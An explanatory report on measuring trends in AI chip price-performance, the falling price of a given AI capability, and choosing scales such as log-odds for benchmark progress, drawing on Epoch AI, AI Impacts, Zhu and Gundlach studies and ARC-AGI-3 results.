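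Researchers disagree about whether tensor operations belong in the same series as ordinary ones. Epoch AI's study of 470 GPUs found no significant difference between the 16-bit and 32-bit trends in price-performance. Epoch suspected that AI Impacts' faster result was based on too few chips, since only nine points lay on the moving minimum. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) argues for a single series. It finds that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, or 62% growth a year, and that studies that separate tensor operations report growth 26 to 37 percentage points lower. Release prices in its data doubled every 5.03 years. If both trends apply to the same chips, 16-bit speed per dollar doubled about every two years (0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 doublings a year).

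The single series better reflects what AI developers gained, since they did switch to tensor cores, but it is a worse basis for extrapolation because it counts a one-time switch as part of a yearly rate. Del Sozzo and colleagues similarly object that Huang's claim of 25-fold progress in five years mixes number formats from 16 bits down to 4, and they consider it implausible that such reductions in precision could continue.

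The number format can even change which chip is most cost-effective. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a gaming card, offered the most 32-bit performance per dollar. With 4-bit integers, Nvidia's RTX 4090 was about ten times as cost-effective.

### Choosing a price

A release price is easy to find but applies to a single date. Market prices show how a chip's price changes over its life, which matters because the cheapest computation on sale often comes from an older chip after a price cut. AI Impacts collected 38,138 market prices for 352 GPUs for its 2020 estimates. The price of single-precision computation fell at a rate of tenfold every 17 years by market prices and every 12.5 years by release prices. Part of the gap arose because the release-price series began in 2007 and the market-price series in 2011. Over roughly the same years, the release-price figure was 13.5 years.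 AI Impacts also noted that the best market price at the start of 2011 was somewhat lower than the best release price, so the market-price series had less far to fall.

Market prices respond to demand as well as to technology. AI Impacts attributed a rise in GPU prices in 2017 to cryptocurrency miners, but ending the data series before that rise changed the single-precision result only from 17 years to 16.

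Hardware costs can also be measured by the price of renting cloud computing. The rent for one of Amazon's machines, on a three-year contract paid in advance, fell from $1.17 an hour in April 2015 to $0.621 in October 2017. For this one machine, a dollar therefore bought about 29% more computing each year without any new chip. Unlike a purchase price, rent also covers electricity, buildings and the provider's profit. AI Impacts estimated that cloud computing in 2015 cost around a hundred times as much as the alternatives, so it excluded cloud computing from a series meant to track the cheapest hardware. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) took cloud computing and new types of chip into account and found that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly, with a slowdown only from the mid-2010s.

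Epoch AI's 2023 study combined purchase and rental prices. It spread each purchase price over an assumed two-year life, and for chips available only for rent it used Google's cloud price minus an assumed 40% profit margin. The two-year assumption doesn't affect the slope if it is equally wrong for every chip. But if companies now keep their chips longer than they used to, the lifetime cost of a computation has fallen faster than such a series shows. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), a chart based on Epoch AI's data, uses only purchase prices and leaves out electricity, cooling and infrastructure.

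Some series use the price of a whole system. Rahman's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (2024) reports an earlier Epoch AI series, which divided the cost of an eight-GPU server by eight to get a cost per GPU. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) provides the data for a second system-level estimate. It found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5× a year from 2019 to 2025, while their hardware cost grew 1.9× a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives growth in performance per dollar of 1.32× a year, close to Rahman's figure. Both are well below 1.49×, but the series cover different years and chips, so the price basis explains at most part of the difference.

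Measured performance per dollar also depends on whose price is used. In its 2026 series, Epoch AI values Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, including Nvidia's high margin, but Google's and Amazon's at roughly what those companies pay their manufacturers. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e offered 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300 at the end of 2025. An outside buyer would probably see a smaller advantage. If spending moved from Nvidia's chips to Google's, average performance per dollar would rise even without technical progress.

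### Adjusting for inflation

Inflation has a small, predictable effect. The annual factor in constant dollars is the factor in current dollars multiplied by one plus the inflation rate. Epoch AI's two figures for 2023–2025, 49% in constant dollars and 45% in current dollars, imply inflation of 2.8%, or 0.012 OOMs, a year. That makes little difference to a series that grows by 0.173 OOMs a year, but subtracting it from AI Impacts' single-precision series, which grows by 0.059 OOMs a year, would lengthen the tenfold time from 17 years to 21.

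The choice of price index can also affect the measured fall in cost. Most of these series use consumer prices, so they compare computing with everything else a household buys. Epoch AI's server-based series used an index of producer prices in the data industry. If cheaper computing lowers such an index, dividing by it removes part of the fall in cost that the series is supposed to measure.

### Choosing the hardware

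Even after speed and price are defined, the measured trend depends on which products are included. In Epoch AI's study of 470 GPUs, performance per dollar in the 32-bit format took 8.2 years to grow tenfold across all of the GPUs. It took 9.8 years for the 57 GPUs that had the best performance per dollar in some month, and 6.9 years for 26 GPUs that researchers commonly used for machine learning.

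Epoch AI pointed out that the last of these trends may partly reflect AI laboratories' budgets rather than improvements in hardware, because the laboratories may have started to buy better GPUs. It therefore preferred the trend for all 470 GPUs. A similar effect may explain why Pilz and colleagues found that speed per chip grew 1.6× a year in the leading supercomputers, compared with 1.38× for AI chips in general at 16 bits.

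A trend based on the cheapest hardware can be misleading, because a single wrong or short-lived price can set the minimum. In 2017, AI Impacts saw very cheap machines appear in the data and then disappear. A real advance in technology would have lasted, so AI Impacts tracked the 95th percentile of the 50 most cost-effective GPUs and ignored the few above it.

A weighted average avoids both problems. In Epoch AI's 2026 series, each chip counts in proportion to the money spent on it, so the average reflects everything buyers purchased, including chips that were poor value. The H20, for example, is a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China under American export controls. In early 2025 it had a third of the H100's performance per dollar and made up about a tenth of spending. Without it, average performance per dollar for that quarter would have been about 9% higher.

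### From four years to twelve

The longest series come from the economist William Nordhaus. To compare machines from very different periods, he converted their speeds into standard operations, a weighted mixture of additions and multiplications. Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, found that computer power grew by 55% a year on average from 1940 to 2001, or tenfold every 5.3 years. Nordhaus's 2002 version of *The Progress of Computing* puts the improvement since 1900 at between one trillion and five trillion times in constant dollars, which is 30% to 35% a year over the century. Yet the whole century before World War II brought a factor of perhaps ten, or about 2% a year, so the average for 1900–2000 describes neither period. Growth after the war was uneven too, at under 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and around 80% from 1980. (*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information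 Technology* contains an argument that the long record is faster than exponential.)

Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* estimates a gain since manual computing of between 1.7 trillion-fold and 76 trillion-fold, depending on the standard of comparison. These estimates differ by a factor of 45, but they equal 12.2 and 13.9 orders of magnitude, so the average rates of progress they imply differ by only about 13%.

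In 2015, AI Impacts reviewed Nordhaus's work and three other collections of data and concluded that computing per dollar had grown about tenfold every four years over the preceding 25 years. The four sources agreed well on recent decades, with estimates of 3.5 to 4 years for tenfold growth. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because two of the sources drew on the same older dataset.

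When AI Impacts looked at recent GPUs in 2017, it found a much slower pace. Peak single-precision speed per dollar was growing tenfold every 10 to 16 years. At the 95th percentile of performance on Passmark, a commercial benchmark, the doubling time was 3.7 years, or about 12 years for a tenfold increase. AI Impacts later added the slower rate to its 2015 page.

Grace (2017), who announced the result for AI Impacts, described the search for data as a mess in which correcting one error mostly exposed several more. She suggested that long-run charts are still usable because they cover ten or fifteen OOMs, so even an error of three OOMs in one point hardly matters. The same errors could hide half an OOM of recent progress.

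Two examples support her claim. If a quantity grows by 15 OOMs in 60 years, its tenfold time is four years, and an error of up to three OOMs in either direction at one end would put the measured tenfold time between 3.3 and 5 years. If it grows by half an OOM in six years, its tenfold time is 12 years, and an error of up to only a factor of two, or 0.3 OOMs, could put the measured tenfold time anywhere from 7.5 to 30 years. AI Impacts also warned that it looked for mistakes mainly when a result seemed unbelievable, so the remaining mistakes were likely to be ones that made the results look believable.

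Noise cannot fully explain the gap between the two rates, because two different GPU datasets both gave about 12 years. The rates also measure different things. The four-year figure covers 25 years, several benchmarks, and some changes in the type of machine. One of its sources, a Wikipedia list of the cheapest hardware, moved to GPUs in its later years, and each such move to a cheaper type of machine makes the trend steeper. The 12-year figure covers only a few years of GPUs. Its peak-speed data also covers only one format, during a period when manufacturers were beginning to devote their chips to another format.

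Grace thought the change of measures probably did not account for the slowdown, but later evidence is mixed. AI Impacts' 2020 estimate of about five years for half-precision fused multiply-adds is close to the old pace, so progress seems to have slowed little, if at all, for the arithmetic that matters most for neural networks. For single precision, Epoch AI found 8.2 years across 470 GPUs, so the slowdown there looks real but smaller than it first appeared.

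The table puts the main series in common units. Except where it says otherwise, the prices are purchase prices.

| Series | Years | Speed | Price and hardware | OOMs a year | Annual factor | Tenfold time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, 2001 | 1940–2001 | Standard operations | Cost of computing, constant dollars | 0.190 | 1.55× | 5.3 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Since the 1940s | MIPS | Computers, 2007 dollars | 0.179 | 1.51× | 5.6 years |
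| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Since the 1940s | FLOP/s, LINPACK | Computers, 2007 dollars | 0.130 | 1.35× | 7.7 years |
| AI Impacts, 2015 | About 1990–2015 | MIPS or FLOP/s | Review of four collections | 0.25 | 1.78× | 4 years |
| AI Impacts, 2017 | About 2011–2017 | FP32 peak | Best GPUs, release price | 0.06–0.10 | 1.15–1.26× | 10–16 years |
| AI Impacts, 2017 | About 2011–2017 | Passmark benchmark | 95th percentile of top 50 GPUs, market price | 0.081 | 1.21× | 12 years |
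| AI Impacts, 2020 | 2011–2020 | FP32 peak | Cheapest GPUs, market price, 2019 dollars | 0.059 | 1.15× | 17 years |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | 2015–2020 | FP16 peak | The same | 0.10 | 1.26× | 10 years |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | 2015–2020 | FP16 fused multiply-add, peak | The same | 0.22 | 1.67× | 4.5 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 2006–2021 | FP32 peak | All 470 GPUs | 0.122 | 1.32× | 8.2 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 2006–2021 | FP32 peak | Best GPUs of each month | 0.102 | 1.26× | 9.8 years |
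| Epoch AI, 2023 | 2010–2023 | FP32 peak | 33 machine-learning chips, two-year life or cloud price | 0.143 | 1.39× | 7.0 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 2023–2025 | Bit-operations, peak | 24 chips, weighted by spending, 2025 dollars | 0.173 | 1.49× | 5.8 years |

Figures in such tables are worth checking against the original source before copying them. Epoch AI's 2022 comparison gives AI Impacts' single-precision tenfold time as 14.7 years, about halfway between the release-price and market-price results. AI Impacts itself preferred the market-price figure of 17 years.

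### Chip generations

Progress was uneven over the period covered by the newest row of the table. Epoch AI publishes the spending and the performance per dollar for each main chip in each quarter, so anyone can recompute the averages. Here are the averages for six of the twelve quarters, relative to an H100 at its 2025 price. The H100 and H200 belong to the Hopper generation, and the GB200 and GB300 belong to the Blackwell generation.

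| Quarter | H100 and H200, share of spending | Blackwell, share of spending | Average performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 48% | 0% | 0.92 |
| 2023 Q4 | 86% | 0% | 0.89 |
| 2024 Q2 | 70% | 0% | 0.98 |
| 2024 Q4 | 51% | 20% | 1.29 |
| 2025 Q2 | 14% | 60% | 1.96 |
| 2025 Q4 | 1% | 79% | 2.33 |

Until mid-2024, performance per dollar grew only about 6% a year. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell. Nearly all of the 49% annual growth came from replacing one generation with the next, because performance per dollar rose much more slowly for individual chips. For the H100 and H200, it rose from 0.80 to 1.00 over the three years, about 8% a year, because Epoch AI's estimated price fell from $30,000 to $26,000 while inflation reduced the value of each dollar. For the GB200, it rose from 1.72 to 1.76 in the first year of sales, entirely because of inflation,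 since Epoch AI assumed a constant price.

In such a series, the measured rate depends heavily on when the period begins and ends. A trend measured up to mid-2024 would have suggested that progress had almost stopped, while one measured from then on would suggest a doubling every year. Neither would be a good forecast. Twelve quarters contain one complete change of generation, which is little evidence for estimating how much progress a typical change brings or how often one comes.

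The growth rate measured between individual chips also depends on which chip the comparison starts from. The V100 came fourteen months after the P100, added tensor cores, and was about six times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic. 16-bit speed grew by 68% a year from the P100 to the Blackwell Ultra, but by 45% a year if the comparison starts with the V100.

A longer period averages over more generations. Bit-operations per dollar rose 37-fold from the P100 to the GB300, or 47% a year over more than nine years, very close to the 49% for 2023–2025. This is some reassurance that the recent figure isn't just the effect of one good generation. But the longer period starts just before tensor cores arrived, so the 47% includes their one-time gain.

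## Measuring the fall in the price of a given AI performance

Cheaper chips are only one reason AI models get cheaper to use. Developers also learn to get the same answers from smaller models, and competition forces sellers to accept lower profits. To measure the combined effect, researchers usually choose a benchmark score and track the lowest price at which anyone sells a model that reaches it. Fixing the score lets them measure progress as a ratio of prices, which has a clear meaning. Calculating performance per dollar would be dubious because a score of 60% is not twice the performance of 30%.

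### The cheapest model above a threshold

Companies sell access to language models by the token, a chunk of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. Input tokens (the text that the customer sends) and output tokens (the text that the model writes) have separate prices. For its study of token prices, Epoch AI averaged the two, giving input three times the weight of output, and then took three steps:

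1. Choose a benchmark and a threshold score, such as the score of the first model to set a new record.
2. Go through the models by release date, keeping each one that reaches the threshold at a lower price than every earlier model that reached it.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of the remaining prices against time.

Here are the models that remain when the benchmark is GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and the threshold is GPT-4's score of 33%.

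| Date | Model | Score | Price per million tokens | Base-10 logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 | 1.57 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 | 1.18 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 | 0.78 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 | −0.30 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 | −0.89 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 | −0.92 |

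The fitted line falls by 1.6 OOMs a year, or 40-fold. Using only the first and last prices gives a lower rate, 27-fold a year, because most of the fall came within eleven weeks in early 2024. Scores on this benchmark have a standard error of about three percentage points, so Claude 3 Haiku's true score might be below the threshold. If it were excluded, two other models from April 2024 would enter the series, and the slope would stay almost the same.

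Epoch AI repeated the procedure for six benchmarks and many thresholds, using prices from November 2021 to February 2025. The rates of decline had a median of 50× a year and the range of 9× to 900× mentioned earlier. In the slowest series, the price of GPT-3.5's level on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, fell from $3.25 in June 2023 to $0.12 in December 2024, or about 9× a year. In the fastest, the price of GPT-4o's level on GPQA Diamond fell from $7.50 to $0.12 in seven months, which is a 63-fold drop. A line through the four prices in that series falls almost 900-fold a year, but this annual figure assumes that the same pace would have continued for another five months.

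When Epoch AI used only data from January 2024 onwards, the median price fall rose from 50× to 200× a year, even though some of the thresholds were older. It took this as a sign that prices had recently started falling faster, but warned that the fastest falls might not last. It also noted that developers may train models on benchmark questions, accidentally or deliberately, which raises scores without making the models more useful. If this became more common after 2024, as Epoch AI suspected, the price of a given score fell faster than the price of the ability the score is supposed to measure.

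### Token prices and task prices

Customers want completed tasks, and the price of a task is the price per token times the number of tokens that the model uses. Suppose a newer model matches an older one's performance at a tenth of the token price, but uses five times as many tokens:

| | Older model | Newer model | Change | Change in OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $1 | 10-fold fall | −1.0 |
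| Tokens per task | 20,000 | 100,000 | 5-fold rise | +0.7 |
| Price per task | $0.20 | $0.10 | 2-fold fall | −0.3 |

Measured in OOMs, progress appears more than three times as large by token price as by task price. This discrepancy is a particular problem with reasoning models, because they write out long working before they answer and customers pay for it as output. Epoch AI therefore left reasoning models out of its token-price study. For the remaining models, it compared six trends in token prices with trends in the cost of running the whole benchmark, and found them similar. The largest difference was between a 400× annual fall in token price and a 200× annual fall in benchmark cost, or 0.3 OOMs a year.

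Token use can also fall. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* compares two models that score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach this score, while in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The cost fell only about threefold, so the price per output token must have nearly tripled. A token-price series based on these two models would show AI getting more expensive, even though the cost of the task was falling by about 5× a year.

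Even the price per token depends on how customers use a model. An AI agent, which works through a task in many steps, sends the same text to the model repeatedly, and many providers charge less for this repeated, or "cached", input. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports a test of coding agents at the list prices of the model Kimi K3. At the lowest reasoning effort, cached input made up 90% of the tokens but 27% of the cost, while output made up under 4% of the tokens and 54% of the cost. An average that weights the uncached input price and the output price 3:1 would be about six times these agents' average cost per token. If that ratio stayed constant, it wouldn't affect the measured rate of price decline, but it changes as use shifts from chatbots to agents.

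Measuring task prices directly is harder because token use varies widely. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) documents large differences between coding tasks, and even between runs of the same task, so a reliable average requires many runs. Runs that used more tokens, and therefore cost more, were not reliably more successful.

### The price of running a benchmark

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) estimated the fall in the cost of running a whole benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's tests by the lowest token prices on archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tracks the AI market. Their data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and include reasoning models. For GPQA Diamond, they had 138 prices for 93 models.

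Instead of choosing one threshold at a time, they fitted an equation to all the scores on a benchmark together:

ln(price) = a + b × ln(s / (1 − s)) + c × t

Here s is the score as a fraction, t is the time in years, and ln(s / (1 − s)) is the log-odds of a correct answer. The coefficient b measures how much more a better score costs at a given date, and c measures how the price of any given score changes from year to year. That price falls by a factor of e^(−c) each year.

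The main estimates use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. For these models, the price fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7 a year on competition mathematics (5.3 to 25.9). The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, was 4.7 a year, but with only 13 data points the interval ran from a slight price rise to a 32-fold fall. The paper's summary figure is 5–10× a year. With all models included, the three rates drop to 3.8×, 7.0× and 1.6×, perhaps because many developers aim for speed or for abilities that these benchmarks don't test.

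The rates also vary with the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues divided GPQA Diamond scores into bands and found that the price fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band and 1.7 a year in the lowest. A single rate for "the price of AI" averages over differences this large.

### A price index for the whole market

Threshold studies follow the cheapest models, but economists who adjust national statistics for inflation need the average change in price across a market. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built such an index from 21,024 list prices, and combined 4,605 benchmark scores into one capability estimate per model. The index comes from a regression similar to the one above:

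log price = constant + β × capability + an effect for each month

The changes in the month effects are the changes in the natural logarithm of price at constant capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, this logarithm fell by an average of 0.51 a year (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), which means the price fell by a factor of 1.67, or 0.22 OOMs, a year.

The price of each model, tracked from month to month, fell by only 0.07 a year. As with AI chips, most of the progress comes from new products, and sellers rarely cut the price of an existing model. The average price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year. But the models also became more capable, and at market prices this improvement was worth 0.58 a year, so the price of a given capability fell by 0.58 − 0.07 = 0.51 a year.

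The estimated value of the improvement depends on the capability estimates. Zhu found signs that six of the ten benchmarks linking older models to newer ones had leaked into training data. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models, but under one treatment of measurement error it reduced the rate from 0.89 to 0.38, because the estimated price difference between weaker and stronger models shrank. The rate ranges from 0.34 to 0.89 across Zhu's main specifications.

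The fall was also uneven. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when several cheap and capable models joined the data, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. An earlier version of the paper included August 2026 and put the rate at 0.73. Zhu dropped that month because its prices came from a different source, and the median price change for models with prices in both July and August was zero.

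The data don't establish whether the price per completed task is rising or falling. One version of the index rises by 0.31 a year from April 2025, another rises by 0.79 from September 2025, and a third falls by 0.48 from March 2026, but all three intervals include zero. The main weakness is that Artificial Analysis measured each model's token use only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply that number to every earlier month. Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result of the earlier version.

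### How far the estimates disagree

Three more estimates help explain the differences. Emberson and Roodman (2026), researchers at Epoch AI whose work Zhu reviews, estimated that the price of the cheapest way to complete tasks, across models and reasoning settings, has fallen 13× a year since 2023. The OECD's quality-adjusted index, which also covers models for media other than text, fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that token prices within market tiers halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones.

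| Study | Period | What it prices | Annual fall | OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2021–2025 | Tokens, cheapest model above a threshold | 50× (9–900×) | 1.70 (0.95–2.95) |
| Epoch AI | From January 2024 | The same | 200× | 2.30 |
| Emberson and Roodman | Since 2023 | Tasks, cheapest route to a given performance | 13× | 1.11 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2024–2025 | Benchmark runs at a given score | 5–10× | 0.70–1.00 |
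| OECD | 2023–2025 | Quality-adjusted index | 2.4× | 0.38 |
| Zhu | 2025–2026 | Tokens at a given capability, average of models | 1.67× (1.4–2.4×) | 0.22 (0.15–0.39) |
| Du | 2020–2026 | Tokens within a market tier | 1.6–1.9× | 0.19–0.27 |

Over two years, the price falls by a factor of 2.8 at Zhu's central rate and by a factor of 2,500 at Epoch AI's median rate. Du's rates belong in a separate category because they are for market tiers, and performance within a tier can change. An economy model today may be far better than one from a few years ago.

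Token use explains part of the gap between Epoch AI's estimates and those of Gundlach and colleagues. In Epoch AI's check, it accounted for at most 0.3 OOMs a year, but that check excluded reasoning models, which use the most tokens. Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that prices may have fallen unusually fast in the early years, before their data begin. This fits poorly with Epoch AI's finding that prices fell faster after January 2024. For both to be right, the slowdown would have to come mainly in 2025, which Epoch AI's data barely cover. Zhu's flat index for early 2026 is consistent with a later slowdown.

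The choice of performance level probably matters more. Epoch AI starts each series with a model that has just set a record, when few others can match it and its price is high. The measured rate therefore includes any steep fall as competitors catch up. Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above a threshold, but chose the median capability of January 2025, which 14 models in the data already exceeded. The lowest price fell by only 0.20 OOMs a year at that threshold, and by 0.36 at the 75th percentile, which 7 models exceeded. So following the cheapest model does not by itself produce a fast rate.

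The average also depends on how models are weighted. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, Zhu's index fell by 0.84 OOMs a year when models were weighted equally and by 1.33 when they were weighted by use. Buyers of those models seem to have gained more than an unweighted average suggests, though the data come from a single marketplace.

### Dividing out hardware and competition

A price can fall because hardware improves, because sellers accept lower margins, or because the model needs less computation. The effects of these causes multiply, so dividing the total price fall by the effects of hardware and margins gives the effect of reduced computation.

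To remove the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight model, so they can't charge much more than it costs to run. Among these models, the price of a given performance fell 4.6× a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7× a year on competition mathematics. They then divided these rates by the improvement in hardware, using Rahman's estimate that performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year. The table shows the same calculation in factors, with OOMs in brackets.

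| | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in price, all models | 5.3× (0.73) | 11.7× (1.07) |
| Fall in price, open-weight models | 4.6× (0.66) | 4.7× (0.67) |
| Competition: all models divided by open-weight | 1.2× (0.06) | 2.5× (0.40) |
| Hardware | 1.3× (0.11) | 1.3× (0.11) |
| Algorithms: open-weight divided by hardware | 3.5× (0.55) | 3.6× (0.56) |

Gundlach and colleagues report 3.2× and 3.3× for algorithms because they treated the 30% improvement as a 30% fall in cost, which would be a 1.43-fold improvement instead of 1.3-fold. This error changes the results by about 10%. With Epoch AI's newer hardware rate of 1.49× a year, the results would be about 3.1×, so the estimate of "around 3×" depends little on the choice of hardware series.

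It is much less certain for other reasons. Even if the hardware rate is exact, dividing the 90% intervals for open-weight models by 1.3 gives 1.7× to 7.4× for science questions and 1.5× to 8.7× for mathematics. The estimate also depends on which models are included. Across all open-weight models, not only those that improved on earlier ones in score or price, the price of a given science score fell just 1.2× a year. That is less than the hardware gain, so the same division would imply that algorithms got slightly worse.

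The division also assumes that margins on open-weight models stayed constant. If competition among the companies that run them increased, some of the 3× came from lower margins. The division further assumes that the cost of running models falls as fast as peak speed per dollar rises, but older chips and slow memory can keep the cost from falling that fast.

The remainder, labeled "algorithms", covers everything else that lowered prices, such as better training data, distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one), mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the model for each token) and software that keeps chips busier. It also includes any error in the other estimates. Some gains don't fit clearly into one category. For example, a chip that handles shorter number formats saves money only if developers make models that tolerate them, so the saving comes partly from hardware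 and partly from algorithms.

### Why the best model can cost more every year

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose by 3× to 18× a year, even as the price of a given score fell. Both can happen because the first trend follows the best model, whose score improves over time, while the second holds the score fixed. Suppose the best model in one year costs $10 to run on a benchmark. A year later, a model with the same score costs $2, a 5-fold fall, but the new best model has a higher score and costs $30, a 3-fold rise.

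A simple formula gives the condition for this. Let the logarithm of the price rise by b for each unit of performance and fall by c each year at constant performance. If the best performance improves by v units a year, the log price of the best model changes by

bv − c

each year. In the example, c is 0.70 OOMs and bv is 1.18, so the price of the best model rises by 0.48 OOMs, or threefold. If developers stopped improving the best score, v would be zero and only the fall would remain. They could also reach higher scores without raising the cost, but only if bv stayed below c.

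Spending therefore accounts for part of the progress in benchmark scores. For models on the price-performance frontier, Gundlach and colleagues found that the log-odds of a correct answer on GPQA Diamond rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 at a constant cost. About half of the improvement was associated with higher spending. The effect of spending was much smaller for software engineering and competition mathematics. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also found little effect, with AI capability doubling around every three months under both strict and loose cost limits. It cautioned that AI systems may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of any given length, which would make progress look more affordable than it is.

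Price differences between models on a single date can be as large as the price drop from several years of progress. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a data-analysis task cost $8.46 on average with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and at most $0.055 with the open-weight model GLM at October 2026 list prices, a difference of about 150-fold, or 2.2 OOMs. The two models don't perform equally well, so a change in the average price customers pay may mean only that they switched models.

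The falling price is the relevant trend for someone who needs a fixed ability, even if that ability is very expensive at first. Epoch AI imagines that the first AI system able to rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model does so at a cost of $50,000. It estimates that the cost of a given capability falls by very roughly 5–10× a year. At that rate, the same job would cost $5,000 to $10,000 after one year and $500 to $2,000 after two.

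## Finding a scale on which capability growth has a meaning

A price has a natural zero, paying nothing, so the ratio of two prices does not depend on the unit. If one chip costs twice as much as another in dollars, it also costs twice as much in yen. The zero of a test score depends on which questions the test's designers included. Suppose a test has 100 hard questions, and one AI model answers 10 correctly while another answers 20, twice as many. If the designers add 100 easy questions that both models can answer, the scores become 110 and 120 out of 200, and the second is only 9% higher, although neither model has changed.

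Random guessing also changes where a benchmark's zero should be. GPQA Diamond offers four answers to each of its science questions, so guessing scores about 25%. GPT-4 Turbo's score of 50% is 1.5 times GPT-4's 33%, but its margin above guessing is about 3 times as large, at 25 points compared with 8.

"Twice as capable" means nothing until someone chooses a scale for capability. Several scales are in use, and progress can be speeding up on one but not on another.

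### Four measures of the same scores

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts AI models into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all the games. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September.

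| Date in 2026 | Best score | Error rate | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 0.50% | 99.50% | 0.005 | −5.29 |
| 24 July | 30.16% | 69.84% | 0.432 | −0.84 |
| 3 September | 62.7% | 37.3% | 1.681 | 0.52 |

The odds are the score divided by the error rate, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The log-odds are zero at a score of 50%, positive above it and negative below it, with no limit in either direction. Here are the two steps on each measure.

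| Measure | March to July | July to September |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in percentage points | 29.7 | 32.5 |
| Rise in the score, as a ratio | 60× | 2.1× |
| Fall in the error rate, as a ratio | 1.4× | 1.9× |
| Gain in log-odds | 4.5 | 1.4 |

The second step is slightly larger in percentage points and clearly larger by error rate, but the first is far larger as a ratio of scores and about three times as large in log-odds.

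The log-odds combine the two ratios in the middle of the table, because they equal the logarithm of the score minus the logarithm of the error rate. The first step raises the log-odds by 4.45, of which 4.10 comes from the rise in the score and 0.35 from the fall in errors. The second step raises them by 1.36, of which 0.73 comes from the score and 0.63 from errors. Log-odds therefore behave like the logarithm of the score near 0% and like the logarithm of the error rate near 100%. They also give the same amount of progress whether we count successes or failures.

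Which measure is best depends on its use. If a company saves the same amount for every task that an AI model completes, percentage points are the right measure. If every failure does damage, the error rate matters more, and going from 99% to 99.9% is a tenfold improvement even though it adds less than one point. Log-odds are useful for comparing progress at different levels of the same test. Many tests have few questions that are extremely easy or extremely hard for the models taking them, so a given improvement in ability adds few points near 0%, many near 50%, and few again near 100%. Log-odds stretch the two ends to compensate, though not necessarily by the right amount for a particular test. (ARC-AGI-3 also rewards models for using few actions, so its score isn't exactly a chance of success, and "odds" is a loose term for it.)

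The two steps also took different amounts of time, about four months for the first and about six weeks for the second. Progress in percentage points was more than three times as fast in the second period, while the log-odds rose by roughly one a month in both. The raw scores therefore show a sharp acceleration and the log-odds show almost none, but three scores are too few to decide which description is better.

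Log-odds are also unreliable near the ends of the scale, where a small error in the score becomes a large error in log-odds. If the March score had been 1% instead of 0.5%, the first step would have been 30× instead of 60×, and 3.8 log-odds instead of 4.5. In percentage points, the step would have shrunk by only 0.5.

The same problem arises near 100%. A model plays ARC-AGI-3's games through a harness, the software that connects it to the games and controls what it can carry over between requests. The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. With this harness, Astra scored 98.6% at maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% at a lower setting. The 1.3-point difference may well be chance,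 but in log-odds it is 2.7, about twice the change from July to September.

Mixing the two harnesses exaggerates progress on any measure, and most of all in log-odds. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article from the technology news site TNW, describes a widely shared comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, scored with the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. The gap in that comparison is 92 points or 9.4 log-odds, but it shrinks to 55 points or 3.0 log-odds when both models use the Standard harness.

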